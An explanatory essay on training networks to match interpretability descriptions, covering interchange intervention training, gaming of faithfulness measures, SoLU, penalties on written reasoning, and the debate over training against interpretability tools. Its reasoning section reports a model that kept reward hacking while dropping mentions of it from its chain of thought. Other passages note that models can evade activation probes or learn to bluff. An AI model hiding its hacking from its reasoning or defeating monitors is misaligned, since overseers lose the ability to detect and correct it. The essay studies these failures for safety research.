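In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps the theorem promises. This is true for only one of the three algorithms for comparing objects, the one that stores the first object. IIA for that algorithm stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small, while the same kind of map was nearly perfect for the other two.

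The main reply is philosophical. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued decades earlier that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Many philosophers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if we can divide the system into parts however we like.

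Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to accept an unrestricted map as a minimal standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. Such a map lets a person control the network in the algorithm's terms, at least in principle. But they deny that every such implementation provides a good explanation. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training.

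Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the results. If the child uses a general method for comparing pairs, it should also work for a pair of arrows. We would have no reason to expect this from a map that depends on peculiarities of the shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. They do not conclude that only linear maps should be allowed, because the right restriction may vary between systems and tasks.

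This standard is more useful than a fixed rule about linearity, but harder to apply. A researcher can calculate IIA immediately, whereas testing a claim about new inputs requires further experiments on inputs unlike those used to train the map.

### What follows for training

In IIT, the researcher fixes the alignment before training, usually to particular units. A fixed, simple alignment cannot supply a missing step as an adjustable map could, so only a change in the network's weights can reduce the loss. In the one-step addition network, for example, training has to raise the output weight on p. The network can still compute in unaligned components, however, and fixing the alignment does not correct for a poor sample of swaps.

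Learning the alignment and the weights together reopens the loophole. Training could find the coordinates p, t − p and q, which give the required 12 without any change to the network. The error would then be zero, so the loss would no longer change the weights, and p would keep its output weight of zero. With a non-linear map, this could happen in much larger networks, since Sutter and colleagues reached IIAs of 80% to 100% with frozen weights. Because the weights were frozen, their experiments do not show how much joint training would change the network and how much it would change the map. But the interchange loss alone does not favor changing the network over changing the map.

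Linear maps are less of a problem if the researcher builds the map into the network afterwards. If no nonlinear function is in the way, the researcher can multiply the map into the weights on either side, which leaves the outputs unchanged and gives each new coordinate its own unit. In the addition network, the unit that held t would then hold t − p, which equals z. The output weights would become 1, 1 and 0, so the network would actually add x and y first and then add z. A nonlinear map generally cannot be absorbed into the existing weights, and discarding it after training also removes the step it supplied.

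A researcher who does not know which units to choose could use DAS to find a rotation, then freeze it while IIT trains the weights. As a baseline, they could run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the untrained copy scores just as highly, the rotation is probably responsible for the score.

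## Overfitting to the description and gaming the measure

A high faithfulness score is evidence that a network follows a description only if networks that compute differently usually score lower. Suppose that one in ten of the networks that solve a task follows the description, and that all of these score at least 99%, as do 1% of the others. A network that scores at least 99% then has about a 92% chance of following the description.

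Now suppose researchers train every network until it scores 99%. Half of them may learn to follow the description, while the rest reach the score in some other way. Five times as many networks now follow the description, but the chance that a high-scoring network follows it falls to 50%. Training toward a description can therefore make more networks follow it and still leave researchers less sure that any one high-scoring network does.

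Gaming the measure in this way requires no intention. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and following the description is only one way to lower it.

### Matching only the sampled interventions

IIT uses a sample of base and source inputs, which may omit important cases. The description of the network that adds three digits is S = x + y, output = S + z, with S paired with unit p. If every source in the sample happens to have the same third digit as its base, the network can fit the sample by storing the whole sum, x + y + z, in p and outputting p.

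With a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 3), swapping p makes the network output 12, as the description requires. With a source of (4, 5, 6), the network outputs 15, but the description still requires 12. The IIA is 100% on pairs like those in training, where the source and base share a third digit, and 10% over all pairs, because one pair in ten shares that digit.

Drawing more pairs in the same way would reveal a different kind of overfitting, in which a large network memorizes the answers to particular pairs, but it would not reveal the problem with the digit grids. The pairs there did not cover every kind of swap, which is why IIT without typed swaps failed on new grids.

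### Moving the computation elsewhere

A measure covers only some properties of a network, so training can improve the measure without changing the computation. Suppose a researcher wants few units to be active and adds the size of every activation to the loss. One unit has an activation of 5 and an output weight of 2, so it contributes 10 to the output. Training can shrink the activation to 0.05 and raise the weight to 200. The unit still contributes 10, but its penalty has fallen by 99%, and anyone who judges units by the size of their activations would think it hardly matters.

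The computation can move to unaligned components, as in the 3x + 2 network that passes IIT, or into small differences between the values of the labelled units, as in concept leakage. If the alignment map is adjustable, the computation can also move into the map itself, which is how almost any network can match an algorithm in the triviality theorem.

### Forcing a network into a wrong description

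The description may also be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is x + y + z, plus 1 when x and y are equal, which happens in 10% of inputs. The researcher doesn't know about this exception. The table compares three networks that all store x + y in p. It reports IIA for swaps of p over all pairs.

| What the network does | Correct answers (%) | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the description exactly | 90 | 100 |
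| Adds 1 whenever x = y | 100 | 90 |
| Adds 1 only when x = y and p equals x + y | 100 | 99.5 |

The network in the last row hides the correction by using a unit that also receives x and y directly and switches off when p doesn't match x + y. Most swaps put a different sum in p, so the correction disappears during most tests. It remains only when the source has the same x + y as the base.

A loss that rewards both correct answers and agreement under swaps would favour this network over the other two. Someone who relied on the description would mispredict one answer in ten, despite a score of 99.5%. A drop in accuracy is safer because the researcher can see it.

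No network can score 100% in both columns, because the full set of pairs includes those that use the same input as base and source, and the description's answer is sometimes wrong on these. If more training and a larger network cannot remove the conflict between the two losses, the description may be wrong.

### Neurons designed to be readable

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe an attempt at Anthropic to make the neurons of language models easier to understand. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things. A likely reason was superposition, which spreads each feature over several neurons, so the researchers replaced the usual activation function with one that discourages it:

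**SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)**

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax function gives each neuron a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of that total. A feature that uses a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much more readable, but models performed as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, a standard operation that subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. This restored performance to that of an original model within about 5% of the same size, even at 50 billion parameters.

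Three evaluators judged how readable neurons were by looking at passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of neurons with SoLU and 35% without it. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%.

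LayerNorm also let the model keep spreading features across several neurons, which SoLU was supposed to prevent. Suppose the inputs to four neurons are (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU reduces them to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm turns these back into (1, −1, 1, −1). The evaluators saw activations from before LayerNorm, where spread-out features look weak, but the rest of the model received those features at full strength.

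One of the researchers checked about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the weaker activations came from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, and LayerNorm may have helped performance for other reasons. But the result fits Elhage and colleagues' suspicion that SoLU made some features easier to interpret by making others harder to find.

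The loss rewarded only good predictions, not readability, and features that got around SoLU improved predictions. The researchers selected for readability themselves by choosing a design that did well on their test. They later became more pessimistic about the test because it covered only strong activations. Further experiments suggested that strong activations are a poor guide to a neuron's weaker ones once researchers start designing models to make the strong ones readable.

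Even so, they considered SoLU an improvement, since it let them understand neurons in early layers that they hadn't been able to understand before. The danger was treating the 60% as a measure of how much of the model they understood.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

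| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, there were 126 hacks for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. The model had mostly stopped using the usual words for hacking, so someone who counted only those words would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

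In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop, though this compares only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that the damage can outlast the run, because developers may use a model's reasoning to start training the next one, which could then inherit the habit of leaving things out. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

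Such training does not always have this effect. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that penalising bad reasoning produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimisation was light. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that reasoning stayed legible in some earlier experiments but became misleading in others.

### How far written reasoning resembles internal computation

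A model's written reasoning is output, and it can also affect the answer because the model processes its earlier words as it continues. But the model can also compute something in its activations without writing it down, much as a network can compute in unaligned components while the aligned ones appear to match the description.

Penalizing certain words in a model's written reasoning rewards their absence, whether or not they affected the answer. Multi-task training similarly rewards a layer for containing a value that the network may not use. IIT differs mainly in that it changes an internal value and requires the answer to change with it. The equivalent for written reasoning would be to replace one step with a step from another problem and train the model to continue from the replacement.

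Google's result is therefore good evidence that optimisation can stop a measure from tracking the behaviour it is supposed to track. We cannot infer from it how often this happens under IIT, where a model would not satisfy the loss simply by leaving something unsaid.

### The dispute over interpretability in training

In early 2026, researchers argued over whether anyone should use interpretability tools to train language models. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath, prompted the debate. He proposes identifying what a model would learn from each training example and then choosing which parts it should learn.

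His example is a text that solves mathematical problems in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the training update into labelled components, so a developer could in principle keep the improvement in mathematics and drop the pirate speech.

McGrath acknowledges that deleting the pirate direction from each update fails, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. He aims to avoid "fighting backprop", which means blocking something that the training data still rewards. He reports that some methods have held up so far, but he does not explain in the essay how they select what to learn.

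The best-known objection comes from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that if developers train a model on the output of a tool they use to detect misbehaviour, the model learns to defeat the tool, and they lose it when they most need it. A reply in *goodfire and training on interpretability* applies this objection to McGrath's proposal. According to the reply, choosing among labelled components would help only if people could label all of them correctly. Otherwise, the unwanted learning would shift into components that nobody understands.

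*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that only experiments can show which stand-ins fail. Training tends to find the easiest way to earn a high reward. A tool must therefore be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to earn one, but if the desired behaviour also earns a high reward, defeating the tool only has to be harder than behaving well.

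According to the post, optimising against a probe that is repeatedly retrained is more worrying than optimising against a fixed one. Repeated retraining puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general, whereas researchers could probably train a new probe after optimising against a fixed one.

A commenter on the post thinks this misses the main problem, which is the loss of an independent check. Developers can still check the written reasoning after training on behaviour, and the activations after training on the reasoning, but after training on the activations they have no deeper level to check. The post's author replies that "activations" covers many tools, some of which may keep working when others fail.

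Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but he thinks some versions could make AI much safer. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world. This is a form of training on interpretability, yet compassion does not usually fade as people grow older.

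Byrnes does not claim that this vindicates Goodfire, and expects the right theory to look quite different from the company's work. A reply to Byrnes on the Alignment Forum suggests that compassion might last because people need an accurate picture of what others feel for many other purposes, and distorting it to avoid discomfort would interfere with them.

This condition also applies to training on descriptions. If the network needs an accurate value of S to answer correctly, it can't easily distort S to satisfy a faithfulness loss. The one-step addition network does not need x + y, so only the faithfulness loss trains it to use that value.

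### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, provide the main experimental evidence for Goodfire's side. They trained the language model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims:

1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picks out the factual claims and checks them with web searches.
2. Probes learn to find claims in Gemma's activations and to predict which are false.
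3. When the probes flag a claim, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a reply.
4. Other probes estimate whether the reply solves the problem. Their score, combined with ratings for relevance and clarity, is the reward.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the reply. Gemma can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing how its own activations represent a false claim.

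The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims before any correction, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced false claims by about 31%, so roughly half of the improvement did not depend on the training.

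Language models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations, but Prasad and colleagues found little sign of this in their study. The reward probes selected equally good replies whether they read activations from the frozen copy or the trained model. Gemma also did not lower its error count by making fewer claims. It averaged 63.6 claims per answer before training and 63.4 after.

The 58% comes from Gemini's judgements of the final answers, not from the probes' own scores. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes, so Gemini and the probes could share some mistakes. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to reduce this risk. They trained for only 360 steps and acknowledge that more optimisation might eventually defeat the probes.

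Even with a frozen copy, some replies may happen to fool the probe. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same design to train a model that writes practice tasks. It also tests a reward based on several probes, optimised for the worst case, to keep the model from overfitting to any one of them.

IIT cannot use this protection, because the purpose of IIT is to change the activations that the loss depends on. The hallucination experiment is encouraging for methods that use internal signals to reward better behaviour, but provides little evidence about methods that require a particular internal computation.

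### Checks that training has not already used

The two toy networks for adding three digits show what different checks can catch. One stores the whole sum in p and was trained only on sources with the same third digit as the base. The other hides the correction for x = y. Both store z in unit q. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each network passes.

| Check | Whole sum in p | Hidden correction |
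|---|---|---|
| Swap p, same third digit in base and source | 100 | 99.5 |
| Swap p, any source | 10 | 99.5 |
| Swap q, which should change only z | 10 | 90 |
| Swap any other unit, which should change nothing | 100 | 82 |

Fresh inputs expose the network that stores the whole sum only if they differ from the training sample in the right way. They do not expose the hidden correction, which works the same way on every input. In practice, fresh inputs have exposed many failures. For example, the program that counted symbols correctly in every test example failed on seven copies of the same symbol.

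New types of intervention can reveal failures that familiar ones miss. Swapping q changes z without disturbing the sum in p, so the hidden correction stays on and produces errors. In real networks trained with strict IIT (SIIT), Gupta and colleagues found that swapping single unaligned components had almost no effect on the answers, but averaging all of those components at once or setting single ones to zero often changed them. But new interventions can give false alarms, so a failure is more convincing if it also predicts mistakes on ordinary inputs.

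A strictness loss applies the check in the table's last row during training. It would penalise the hidden correction, because swapping the unit that adds 1 changes the answer on 18% of pairs. SIIT greatly reduced the influence of unaligned components compared with IIT, which is good evidence that such a loss works on the interventions it includes. But a high strict IIA is then no longer an independent result, because strictness has become another training target.

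McGrath proposes keeping some tools out of training. Developers would train with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and reserve slower, more thorough ones for a final test. These could include AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. He describes this as hypothetical and notes that the tools would be less independent if they all relied on the same assumption about how networks store information. A simple separate test worked for the handwritten digits with grey squares, where training penalised gradients and the test used random squares.

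A tool kept out of training can still become inaccurate as the model changes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a model could derive the answer to a problem, then froze the probe while the model trained. A positive score meant the probe classified the answer as derivable. In ten runs where the model learned to bluff, the average score for problems without a derivable answer was between +2 and +13, so the probe often misclassified these problems.

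Problems with a derivable answer still scored much higher, at +22 to +27 on average. Given one random problem of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so a new cutoff could restore much of its accuracy. The training did not reward the model for changing the probe's score, so this is evidence about ordinary drift. Deliberately optimising the model to change that score could do more damage.

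Researchers can also overfit to a held-out test without adding it to the loss. Suppose a training method that doesn't work has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a team tries 20 such methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the team keeps the methods that pass, it has optimised against the test by hand and needs another test that it didn't use to choose them.
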